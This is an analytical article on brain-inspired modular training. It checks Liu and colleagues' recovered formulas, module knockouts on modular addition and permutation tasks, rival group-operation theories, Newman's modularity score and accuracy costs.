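The approximation works because its linear terms nearly cancel. Near zero, σ(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4, so 1.84σ(1.53x) is approximately 1.41x + 1.08x². Adding −1.33x leaves 0.08x + 1.08x². The leftover 0.08x makes the approximation better on the right than on the left. In the interview, Liu says the team had not thought of this trick beforehand. A single neuron could compute a square if it operated at SiLU's minimum, but training seldom starts there, so the trained network usually combines two neurons whose linear terms cancel. Lin and colleagues had used the same principle for multiplication, showing that σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v) is approximately a constant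 times uv when u and v are small, so four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers.

The y₁ half of the graph has five active hidden neurons, three in the first layer and two in the second. The formulas for the square and the sine contain only three nonlinear terms in total, so the other two neurons presumably act as copy gates for the linear terms, such as −1.33x₂.

The preprint labels one of the other two recovered formulas sin(x), but it approximates sin(πx), the actual target. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.05, while sin(0.5π) is 1 and sin(0.5) is 0.48. It is off by about 0.3 at both ends of the range. The other formula, for the cube, has a stated range of −1 to 1, but its input in the network is x₁ + x₃, which runs from −2 to 2. It gives 3.38 at 1.5, where the cube is 3.375, but only 6.95 at 2, where the cube is 8. Few training examples have a sum near 2, so an error there adds little to the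 loss.

A written-out formula also lets us calculate the network's output for untested inputs. When Labenz asked about inputs outside the training range, Liu expected the network to fail but had not tried it. The network's formula for the square supports this guess. At x = 2 it gives 2.72 instead of 4, and for larger x it approaches a straight line with a slope of about 1.5.

Liu and colleagues knew the answers in advance, so in the last step they only had to check that a piece of the network resembled x². Someone without the answer would have −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), which a polynomial such as 0.08x + 1.08x² − 0.21x⁴ fits better near zero than x² does. Readers would choose x² only if they preferred simpler formulas. The split into two halves does not depend on that preference, and it is the kind of result Liu and colleagues emphasise when they propose BIMT as a supplement to searching for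 exact formulas.

### Shared squares and a hidden sum

The feature-sharing task has three outputs, x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². A network that handled each output separately would compute six squares, but three are enough if the outputs share them. After BIMT, one layer had exactly three active neurons, one for each square.

The recovered formula for these squares is different from the one in the independence network:

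x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)]

One inner neuron responds mostly to positive x and the other mostly to negative x. Far from zero, their weighted activations rise with slopes of 3.72 and 3.58, so their sum is a nearly symmetrical V with a rounded bottom. The outer neuron bends this V closer to a parabola. The errors in the table are at most about 0.025. The second network's wiring for a square therefore differs from the first's, but both produce the same curve, which a reader can see by plotting a neuron's activation against its input.

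In the compositionality task, the target is the distance between two points,

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) = √I

Here the graph narrows to one active neuron in layer A3. All information about the four inputs passes through that neuron, so its activation must determine the output. Liu and colleagues found that this activation was highly correlated with I, the sum under the square root.

The bottleneck alone would not have proved that the neuron holds I, because a neuron holding √I, or any other increasing function of I, would also determine the output and correlate with I. The plots are more informative than the correlation because they show the remaining layers turning the activation into an approximate square root. If the neuron already held √I, those layers would only have to copy it.

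The formula given for this last step is

1.60√(a − 1.24) ≈ 0.80σ(1.04a) − 1.18σ(−2.26a + 2.44) − 0.18

where a is the neuron's activation, between 1.24 and 3.66. Since 1.60² is 2.56, the left side equals √I if a = 1.24 + I/2.56. The activation is then 1.24 when the two points coincide and rises by 0.39 for each unit of I.

The right side fits badly. At a = 1.24 the formula gives a distance of 0.80 instead of 0. Some error is unavoidable there, because a square root is infinitely steep at zero and a few smooth neurons cannot reproduce that. But the formula is too high by more than 0.1 everywhere in the stated range, and at a = 2 it gives 1.57 instead of 1.39. The network has a test loss of 0.0013, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04, so the printed coefficients cannot accurately reproduce what it computes, even if the description of the neuron is right. Running the written-out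 formula on the test data alongside the network would reveal this kind of mismatch.

### A decision rule for two moons

The two-moons dataset consists of points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents. The network takes a point's horizontal coordinate x₁ and vertical coordinate x₂ and predicts which crescent the point belongs to. A final step called softmax converts the scores for the two crescents into probabilities.

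Liu and colleagues divide the training into three phases:

- Up to step 1,000, the network mainly learns to fit the data and loses a few connections.
- From step 1,000 to step 3,000, it becomes sparse, with connections to both class outputs.
- After step 3,000, the connections to the second class disappear, and all useful neurons connect to the first.

KindXiaoming's repository has a video of the process. The value of λ is unclear because both versions of the paper refer back to the settings for the formula tasks, which set λ to 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, but the journal version also gives λ as 0.01. If the formula-task schedule applies, the third phase begins before the penalty reaches its full strength.

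In the final graph, one of the two outputs has no visible connections. This is harmless because softmax gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, so the probability depends only on their difference. If s₂ stays at zero, s₁ alone can determine the probability, and the network avoids the penalty on a second set of connections.

Six hidden neurons remain, four in the first layer and two in the second. The first four are

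h₁ = σ(1.44x₂ + 1.43)
h₂ = σ(1.34x₁)
h₃ = σ(−3.29x₁ − 0.17)
h₄ = σ(2.32x₁ − 2.07)

and the score for the class that Liu and colleagues colour green is

s = 5.16h₁ − 6.36σ(−0.86h₁ + 1.72h₂ − 2.47h₃ + 1.99h₄)

A point is green if s is positive. Only h₁ depends on the point's height. The other three depend only on its horizontal position, so the rule compares the height with a curve made from three bends. The formula shows only one curved neuron in the second layer, so the other one probably copies h₁.

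As printed, though, this formula can't be quite right for the standard dataset. It puts both (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) in the green class with near certainty, but they lie on different moons. The formula may contain a misprint, or the authors may have scaled their data differently. The trained network itself classified every test point correctly.

Liu and colleagues tested each visible weight by setting it alone to zero and redrawing the boundary between the classes. Every removal could cause misclassifications, so none of the visible weights was redundant. For example, removing the weight from x₁ to h₃ leaves h₃ constant, and the boundary loses the bend that h₃ supplied. The redrawn boundaries show how each weight affects the whole rule, but they don't divide the rule into steps with separate purposes.

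Liu doubts that such steps exist. In the interview, he suggests that the task may have no subtasks, in which case the whole network is a single module. He also says that the graph looks completely different with another random seed, which he takes as a further sign that it has no consistent modules. The two-moons network is still small enough to write down and read in full, mainly because it is sparse rather than because it is modular.

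### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network for this task has the three-dimensional layout, with the pixels fixed in place.

During training, the region of the image with visible connections shrank towards the middle. The pixels near the edge are always zero, so the penalty can shrink their weights without affecting the prediction. A plain L1 penalty would do the same. The shrinking shows that the network stopped using uninformative pixels, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises a digit.

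Liu and colleagues looked at the first layer of weights. The weights from all the pixels to one neuron form an image that shows where ink raises the neuron's input and where it lowers it. The researchers ranked the neurons by the sum of the absolute values of these weights and found 38 with large scores. These neurons' images looked more complex than edge detectors, with patterns that extended across much of the digit. Liu and colleagues compare them to intermediate or high-level features in convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but do not say what any of the 38 detects.

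The middle layer of weights was mostly negative and the last layer mostly positive. Liu and colleagues call this "pattern mismatching". If a first-layer neuron responds to a pattern and has a negative weight to a neuron that supports the digit 8, the pattern counts as evidence against an 8. The network would thus work largely by ruling digits out. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that networks with one or three hidden layers gave similar results, and that he did not fully understand why.

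The evidence for this reading is inconsistent. The preprint's appendix first repeats that the middle layer is mostly negative, then states the opposite a few lines later. The caption of the plot meant to settle the matter also reverses the signs. Training the network and counting the signs would test the pattern-mismatching reading before anyone relies on it.

The program also swapped the outputs for 1 and 7 until they were neighbours, and Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the two digits are similar. That is plausible, since outputs that use the same hidden neurons have shorter connections when they are side by side. But when ten outputs are in a row in random order, any given pair has a one in five chance of being adjacent. Placing 4 beside 9 or 3 beside 8 would have seemed just as meaningful, so one sensible pair is weak evidence for this explanation.

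One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that interpretation already becomes more difficult with this network, the largest of Liu and colleagues' examples. Size is part of the difficulty, because each of the 38 features is a pattern of weights over hundreds of pixels, whereas the two-moons rule fits on a few lines. The reader also has no known formula to compare with, and so has to judge whether a feature looks like part of a digit. The network may also contain few modules. Its Newman's score Q is 0.24, compared with 0.58 for the independence task, and Liu notes that even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, gets more than 90 per cent of MNIST right. Liu and colleagues accept in the journal version that connectivity graphs are only useful for small networks.

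A program can do some of this reading. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used activation patching to look for a circuit that detects circles in MNIST networks trained in five ways, including BIMT. The method starts with two images that differ mainly in the feature of interest, such as an 8 and a 3. The program runs the network on the 3, replaces one neuron's activation with its value for the 8, and measures how close the outputs come to those for the 8. After testing each neuron this way, it keeps the k neurons in each layer that bring the outputs closest. Nainani used 5 and 6 as a second pair, and reports that BIMT gave better and sparser circuits in less time than the other training methods.

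This replaces judgement by eye with a measurement, but "circle detector" is still an interpretation. The program returns k neurons per layer whether or not the network has a circuit for circles. Neurons that turn a 3 into an 8 might respond to strokes on the left of the image, where the two digits differ. A 6 differs from a 5 mainly in its lower left, so even neurons that rank highly for both pairs could be responding to a stroke there. A better test would add digits whose loops close somewhere else, such as 9.

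## Checking that the visible modules do what they seem to do

A module in a connectivity graph is a hypothesis, because the graph doesn't show that the module's neurons share a single function or that the network's answers depend on them. Clune and colleagues found in their evolved networks that wiring costs can produce modules even on tasks with no natural parts.

Liu and colleagues test their interpretations most strictly on two algebra tasks. The mathematics of both is fully known, so a reader can disable a module and compare the damage with what an explanation predicts, or compare the neurons' values with the quantities the explanation requires. Retraining the network shows whether the same modules reappear.

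### Addition on a clock with 59 hours

In the first task, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and has to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. For example, 40 and 30 give 11. The network trains on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs. It receives each number as a token, an arbitrary symbol rather than a quantity. Each token has its own embedding of 32 values, which start out random and change during training. The two embeddings pass through two hidden layers, and the network then scores each of the 59 possible answers.

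After BIMT, the graph looked like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues label A, B and C. Each root is a module with a few embedding neurons of its own. When they plotted module A's embedding values for all 59 numbers, the points formed a circle. Module B's points formed another circle, and module C's formed a bow tie in three dimensions.

Circles suit this task because adding two numbers becomes turning through two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe how a network can use them. For modulus 59, the embedding of a contains cos(2πka/59) and sin(2πka/59). Here k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to 58 winds around the circle. The hidden neurons combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, 2πk(a + b)/59. The score for each candidate answer c is then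 proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

which is highest when c is the right answer.

In an ordinary network, researchers usually need a statistical method such as principal component analysis to find the circles, because each one is spread over many neurons. In the BIMT network, the circles lay directly along a few individual neurons. Liu and colleagues think this is because the penalty also covers the embeddings, so spreading a circle over more neurons would increase the penalty.

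They then knocked out one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C, so the network needs all three modules. Guessing would give 1.7%. The three percentages match 531, 1,021 and 1,172 correct answers out of all 3,481 pairs, so the test probably included pairs from the training set, but that wouldn't change the conclusion.

### Whether the modules vote

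The knockout results rule out literal voting among the modules, though Liu and colleagues describe the modules' cooperation as "similar to majority voting for error correction".

When the three modules were removed one at a time, accuracy averaged 26%, which is too low for the modules to be voting by simple majority, with each naming one answer. The complete network gets every pair right, so under majority voting at least two modules would have to be right on every pair. If all three were right, removing one would change nothing. If one were wrong, removing it would leave two that are right, and removing either of the others would leave a tie. So the average accuracy would be at least 67% if ties were decided by chance, and at least 33% even if every tie went to the wrong answer.

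Adding up partial evidence fits the results better. With a single circle of frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score cos(2π/59), or about 0.994. A different frequency gives the same small gap and only changes which wrong answers come second. But two answers close together on one circle can be far apart on another, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. The table uses frequencies 1, 8 and 13 as an example.

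| Frequencies | Score of the right answer | Highest score of a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 8 | 2 | 1.684 | 0.316 |
| 1, 8 and 13 | 3 | 1.838 | 1.162 |

Frequencies 1 and 13 together give a gap of 0.336, and so do 8 and 13. Losing any one of the three frequencies therefore cuts the gap to less than a third.

With exact arithmetic, even the smallest gap would be enough, because the right answer always has the highest score. But a real network computes the cosines only roughly. If each score can be off by 0.3, a wrong answer can overtake the right one whenever the gap is below 0.6. Such a network could make mistakes with any two of these frequencies but none with all three. The example shows how modules can have perfect accuracy together but poor accuracy in pairs, though it is not a fitted model of the BIMT network, whose third module isn't a simple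 circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, analyse the same sum of cosines and prove that more frequencies tend to separate the right answer further from the others. For modulus 59, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than 0.4. They found some networks that used a single frequency, but only at the edges of their search over training settings.

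Experiments by McCracken and colleagues also suggest why the BIMT network has so few modules. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency, which would be 29 for modulus 59. Adding trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, though they don't know why. The BIMT network has both, so ordinary training might also have left it with only a few frequencies.

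Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested the summing account more directly in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. (Grokking is a sudden jump in test accuracy long after a network has memorised its training examples.) They trained networks to add modulo 31, ranked the 15 possible frequencies by their strength in the first layer, and kept only the strongest. Accuracy was 23% with two frequencies, 57% with four, 86% with six and 97% with eight, a gradual rise that the summing account predicts. Removing the two strongest frequencies still left accuracy at 83%, because these networks had many others, whereas a network with only three modules has much less redundancy.

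Some papers use "majority voting" more loosely. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for a sum over neurons. They describe each neuron's signal as a peak at the right answer plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase, the angle at which its wave starts. Because the phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels in the sum, but peaks remain at 2a and 2b, half as high as the one at a + b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a similar analysis, reports that the neurons also divide almost evenly among the frequencies. If Liu and colleagues mean voting in this sense, their description is defensible. But "error correction" suggests spare capacity, and the network would not survive the loss of a module.

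### Nine neurons and a 3 × 3 matrix

In the second task, the network has to identify the single permutation equivalent to applying two permutations of four objects, one after the other. The 24 possible permutations form the group S₄. The training settings were the same as for addition. The graph was again visibly modular, and only nine embedding neurons stayed active.

Liu and colleagues say this number exactly matches the theory of Chughtai and colleagues, which uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. S₄ has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which rotate and reflect a tetrahedron so that its four corners change places. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of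 the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a plane.

A 3 × 3 matrix has nine entries, and the network has nine active neurons. But one of these neurons is +1 for every even permutation (one produced by an even number of swaps) and −1 for every odd one. This value is the permutation's sign, which is a separate representation by 1 × 1 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues use a theorem that the entries of different irreducible representations (those that don't split into smaller ones) are orthogonal, so no weighted sum of the nine matrix entries gives the sign. The sign is the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix, and computing it means multiplying entries together. The sign neuron leaves only eight others for the nine independent entries. A network that stored both representations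 in full would need ten neurons.

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues tested the claimed match and found that it fails. They looked for the linear transformation of the nine matrix entries that came closest to the nine embedding values across all 24 permutations. The best fit left a residual of 0.56, where 0 would be a perfect match, so more than half of the embedding's total squared size remained unexplained. Restarting the fit with 100 random seeds gave the same minimum, which shows that the fit is reliable. But every restart used the same trained network, so other networks might give a different result. They still claim exact agreement in the main text of the journal version.

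They guess that the network combines several representations into a sparser one. The embedding uses about 80 of its 216 values by an entropy-based measure, compared with 108 to 153 for three versions of the tetrahedron's matrices. The guess is plausible because the penalty favours embeddings with few large values, but they didn't identify the representations.

Each of the other eight neurons is zero for some permutations and close to +1 or −1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues note that the sets of permutations that give a neuron the same value correspond to subgroups or cosets. For example, the six permutations that leave the fourth object in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives one of the six. The six that move the fourth object to first place form a coset of that subgroup.

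### Two explanations for the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival theory based on cosets in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated Chughtai and colleagues' setup for permutations of five and six objects, but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices that give a permutation's sign. Instead, a typical neuron receives one value from each input permutation, and the two values cancel when the combined permutation is in a particular coset, so if the neuron fires, the answer is outside that coset. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every answer except one.

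Both teams ran knockout tests and got the results they expected. In a network for five objects, Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the product of two 4 × 4 matrices. The loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't follow cosets, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

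Stander and colleagues then looked for an experiment that could distinguish the theories. The networks' activation function turns negative inputs into zero, which loses information that a coset neuron could use. If the coset theory is right, replacing this function with the absolute value should therefore lower the loss, whereas the matrix theory gives no reason to expect this. The loss fell when they made the change.

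Even this evidence is weaker than it seems. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network they knew the coset theory could not explain, and the results again seemed to support the theory. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation when they fail, but weaker evidence for it when they succeed.

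Wu and colleagues use a stricter test. They write a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, in less time than checking every input would take. If the explanation misses something important, the proven minimum is too low to be useful. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the minimum proven from the coset theory was 0% every time. Their own explanation combines the two theories. In it, each neuron follows the matrices of one representation as they move a small set of points around, which also makes the neuron's values constant on cosets. With this explanation, the program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but nothing for roughly half. When they examined the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation.

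For S₄, the points that Wu and colleagues extracted from a trained network's weights are the corners of a tetrahedron. The 3 × 3 representation therefore occurs in ordinary networks trained on this task, so Liu and colleagues had good reason to look for it, although their nine neurons aren't a copy of it.

### Whether all networks learn one algorithm

Interpreting one network is more useful if other networks solve the task the same way. Chughtai and colleagues found that they only partly do. In 50 training runs on permutations of five objects, the networks most often learned two representations, typically the sign representation and a 4 × 4 one. Some learned more, and the choice varied between runs with the same data and architecture. They call this "weak universality", meaning that the networks share a general method but not the particular circuits.

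For modular addition, the evidence for a shared method is stronger. Earlier researchers had described two circuits, the "clock", which adds the two angles, and the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate that all the sets share. They tested networks with one to four layers on many moduli. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares thousands of trained networks by the shape of their internal representations. The shape is a disc or a torus, depending on how the neurons' phases for the two inputs are related.

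Sager and colleagues varied the training method instead. Every method that generalised produced the same computation with circles, but the share of first-hidden-layer neurons involved ranged from about half to nearly all. The size of a module in a connectivity graph may therefore depend more on the training method than on the algorithm the network learns. BIMT adds a strong preference for small circuits, so a small module isn't evidence that the task needs only a few neurons.

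### Training the same network again

Liu and colleagues tested how stable the addition graph is by adding random noise to the initial weights. Noise with a standard deviation of one millionth was enough to change the final graph. The modules stayed mostly in the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output were quite different. They suspect that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference leads to another solution. Swaps could cause some of these, because a tiny difference in the wiring penalty can decide which of two nearly equal swaps the program makes.

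Different random seeds changed the graphs more. The tree shape persisted, as did a repeated pattern in which three neurons in the first hidden layer connect to one in the second. The number of modules was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for majority voting, presumably because an odd number of voters can't tie. Summed scores almost never tie, so summing gives no reason to expect an odd number. Chance is also hard to rule out with few runs. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, a set of five runs would have a 19% chance of producing at least four odd numbers.

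Newman's modularity score Q varies much less between seeds than the graphs do. Over five seeds, it was 0.535 ± 0.027 for modular addition and 0.634 ± 0.043 for permutations. A user can therefore expect a new run to produce a modular network, but not necessarily one with the same modules.

Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity among the method's limitations and suggest that the shared overall structure might be enough for interpretation. They want a theory of when two networks are equivalent, so that users can tell superficial changes from fundamental ones.

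For modular addition, part of such a theory is simple. Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 59 only relabels the tokens and turns frequencies 1, 8 and 13 into 2, 16 and 26. Two networks with these sets of frequencies have different circles but the same gaps between right and wrong answers. A user can find the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to each neuron's 59 embedding values, then check whether multiplying by some number turns one network's set into the other's. If it does, the difference in frequencies is superficial. Most tasks have no known symmetry like this, so a user has to compare what the modules do instead.

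### What to repeat before trusting a reading

The first check is to retrain the network, because this takes only minutes at this size, though not for a language model. Retraining should use new seeds as well as small noise, since noise alone left the modules mostly in place. Five runs are a bare minimum, because a feature that appears in all five could still be missing from up to 45% of runs in general, at 95% confidence. If it appears in all of ten runs, that limit falls to 26%.

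In each run, the user should knock out every module separately, then every pair, so that each module also runs alone. Pairs matter because when two modules have the same function, removing only one may do no harm. It also helps to remove the same number of randomly chosen active neurons for comparison. In Sager and colleagues' networks, removing the six strongest frequencies cut accuracy to 19%, but removing six at random cut it to 62%.

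How the user removes a neuron can change the result. The simplest method is to set its activation to zero, but some of Sager and colleagues' networks had 20 to 50 neurons that were active on every input and added a constant to all the scores. Setting these neurons to zero seemed to have a large effect on the right answer's score, but it shifted the other scores equally. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over all inputs changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. If setting a module to zero affects the network's answers but replacing its activations with their averages does not, the network needs only the module's average output.

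Finally, before running the test, the user should write down what their interpretation and a rival one each predict. In the addition network, "the modules vote" and "the modules add up evidence" both predict that removing a module does some harm. They differ only in how much harm they predict, and Liu and colleagues' paper already included the percentages needed to check this.

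## Counting the cost in accuracy and compute

Training has to balance the length penalty against the prediction error, so a BIMT network usually fits its data somewhat worse than an ordinary one. The penalty and the swaps also require extra computation. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much modularity the user gets, which the preprint did not quantify. Liu and colleagues added Newman's modularity score Q after one of the journal's reviewers asked for it.

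### How Q scores a network

Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, wanted an objective way to decide how many groups a network divides into. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) writes their score, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance, as a sum over groups:

Q = Σ [l/M − (d/2M)²]

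Here M is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the total number of connection ends at the group's neurons. The network has 2M ends, so if they were paired at random, the probability that a connection has both ends in the group would be about (d/2M)².

Each network in the table has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, divided into a left half and a right half. In the first and simplest network, each half is a chain from input to hidden neuron to output. The second adds a connection from the left input to the right hidden neuron, and the third has every possible connection between neighbouring layers.

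| Network | Connections | Share inside the halves | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate chains | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One cross connection added | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Every connection present | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For weighted networks, sums of absolute weights replace the counts. If the cross connection in the second network has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a weight of 1, Q is 0.476, nearly as high as for the separate chains.

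With K groups, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, so two groups score at most 0.5 and three at most 0.667. But a high score doesn't always reflect what a reader would call modules. A single chain of eleven neurons has no natural break, yet cutting it into groups of four, three and four gives a Q of 0.465, because a sparse network has many places where a cut severs only one connection. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) reports that scores of 0.3 to 0.4 usually go with well-defined groups, but that the highest attainable Q tends to grow with network size and can be very high in random networks. A user should therefore compare a score with that of a random network of the same size and sparsity.

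A further problem, which Soligo and colleagues point out, is that the chance term is calculated as if any two neurons could connect, whereas a multi-layer perceptron only has connections between neighbouring layers. A module that runs from input to output therefore has fewer internal connections than the formula predicts, and the search for the highest Q tends to split it. The search can also group an input with the many hidden neurons it feeds, so that the group covers only a single layer of weights.

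### Modularity on eight tasks

Liu and colleagues trained networks on eight tasks with no penalty, with L1 alone, and with BIMT, using five random seeds each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Q.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas: independence | 0.207 ± 0.025 | 0.512 ± 0.042 | 0.581 ± 0.042 |
| Formulas: feature sharing | 0.151 ± 0.015 | 0.456 ± 0.035 | 0.543 ± 0.063 |
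| Formulas: compositionality | 0.145 ± 0.023 | 0.328 ± 0.027 | 0.392 ± 0.021 |
| Two moons | 0.291 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.016 | 0.338 ± 0.039 |
| Modular addition | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 |
| Permutations of four objects | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 |
| Regression with a small transformer | 0.085 ± 0.014 | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.161 ± 0.013 |
| MNIST digits | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 |

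BIMT has the highest average on every task. The gain over ordinary training is least certain for two moons, where it is only about twice its standard error.

L1 alone accounts for much of the gain, though. Its share is 71 to 82 per cent on the three formula tasks and modular addition, and about half on permutations. This agrees with Clune and colleagues' control experiment, where length made little difference. BIMT adds more on MNIST, where L1 accounts for only 16 per cent of the gain, and on the transformer task, where L1 accounts for none, but the final scores on both tasks are still low.

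The connectivity graph for the independence task has two visibly separate halves, but the division with the highest Q usually doesn't match them. A division into two groups can score at most 0.5, and the average was 0.581, so the highest-scoring division usually had three or more groups and must have split at least one of the halves.

### Whether the drop in performance is modest

Liu and colleagues say that BIMT causes "no or a modest performance drop". In four of their tasks, the network predicts a number, and the table lists the squared-error loss for these tasks in units of 0.00001.

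| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | BIMT relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 520 ± 100 | 790 ± 80 | 740 ± 100 | 1.4 times |
| Feature sharing | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.5 | 7.3 times |
| Compositionality | 12 ± 5 | 18 ± 4 | 130 ± 30 | 10.8 times |
| Small transformer | 7.8 ± 1.8 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 18 ± 4 | 2.3 times |

The loss rises sevenfold on one task and elevenfold on the other, which is hard to call "modest", especially when L1 alone raises it by 9 and 50 per cent. The choice of seeds does not explain these increases, since the preprint, which had no L1 column and no averages over seeds, showed increases of about eightfold and elevenfold.

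The errors are small in absolute terms. On the compositionality task, where the network outputs distances between 0 and 2.83, the typical error (the square root of the loss) rises from 0.011 to 0.036, and the share of the variation in distance that the network fails to explain rises from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. That is accurate enough to learn that the network computes a sum and then takes its square root, but it makes the network much less useful for recovering exact coefficients or making precise predictions.

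BIMT barely reduces accuracy on the four classification tasks. Networks trained with no penalty, with L1 or with BIMT all reach 100 per cent on two moons, modular addition and permutations. On MNIST, accuracy is 98.5 per cent with no penalty, 98.4 with L1 and 98.2 with BIMT. BIMT therefore makes 30 more errors per 10,000 images than training with no penalty, but five seeds are too few to clearly distinguish this difference from chance.

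However, accuracy only measures whether the right answer gets the highest score, so a network can become much less confident, and its loss can rise many times over, before its accuracy changes. Three of the four tasks started at the accuracy ceiling. Reporting the loss for these tasks as well would show whether BIMT really harms performance less in classification than in regression, or only appears to because accuracy doesn't capture the harm.

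Some of the extra loss may also be avoidable, because the penalty is still shrinking useful weights when training ends. Soligo and colleagues improved their agents' performance with a final round of training without the penalty. If a similar final round brought the loss on the formula tasks back down, shrunken weights would explain the extra loss. If it didn't, either the sparse network would be too small for the formula or training would have reached a worse solution.

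### Were the penalties equally strong?

A fair comparison with L1 requires retuning λ, but Liu and colleagues do not give λ for the L1 networks in the main text. If they only set the width A to zero and kept the same λ, the L1 penalty on the formula tasks would initially be nearly eight times weaker than BIMT's, so a low loss would be unsurprising.

The L1 penalty probably wasn't negligible, since it raised the loss on the independence task about as much as BIMT did. BIMT had a lower loss than L1 in Liu and colleagues' comparison of five training methods, but a much higher loss on feature sharing and compositionality. Without the penalty strengths, a reader can't tell whether the tasks or the settings explain this difference.

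It would be better to compare the methods by training with each at many penalty strengths (λ) and plotting performance against modularity. Soligo and colleagues did this for their grid-world agents. To reach similar performance, they needed λ between 0.005 and 0.1 with distance weighting but between 0.0005 and 0.01 without it, so a single value for both would have been off by a factor of ten.

Their agents also provide an independent estimate of how much the penalty reduces performance. At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the average return, which equals the success rate in these environments, fell by 11.4 per cent when the agent had to avoid moving obstacles on a flat grid, 12.5 per cent when it had to do so on a three-dimensional grid, and only 0.8 per cent when it had to reach the correct one of two keys. The first two are heavy losses for an agent that has to work reliably.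 Recurrent networks also show a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

### Sparsity or modularity

The journal's first reviewer called the usefulness of BIMT questionable because it lowers performance, and asked whether modules ever improve performance. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the drop but replied that modularity can help a network that learns several tasks in turn, and that whether it helps depends on the structure of the task and the performance measure. They also admitted that they could not tell whether sparsity or modularity caused the drop. Another reviewer had doubts about scale but thought the insights from the graphs would be valuable to scientists even though the networks performed worse.

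In the two tables, L1 achieves about three quarters of BIMT's gain in Q on feature sharing and compositionality with little extra loss, and the last quarter comes with nearly all of the extra loss. That loss may result from greater modularity, but it could equally result from greater sparsity, because the pruning curves from the five-method comparison suggest that BIMT may have left fewer active connections than L1 did.

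Soligo and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They removed the distance weighting and the swaps in turn and compared agents with equal returns. They used two measures in place of Q. Isolation is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside the module. Correlation alignment is how well groups found from the weights match groups of neurons that are active together, so it links the wiring to function.

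Distance weighting and swaps both raised isolation, but the gains shrank as the penalty grew. Soligo and colleagues suspect that a very sparse network has separate pathways whether or not its connections are short. Distance weighting also raised correlation alignment, increasingly so as the penalty grew, but swaps did not. At equal returns, distance weighting made the networks less sparse, though swaps offset this. In these agents, then, distance weighting improved the match between wiring and function without relying on extra sparsity. This is the best evidence so far that taking connection length into account has an effect of its own.

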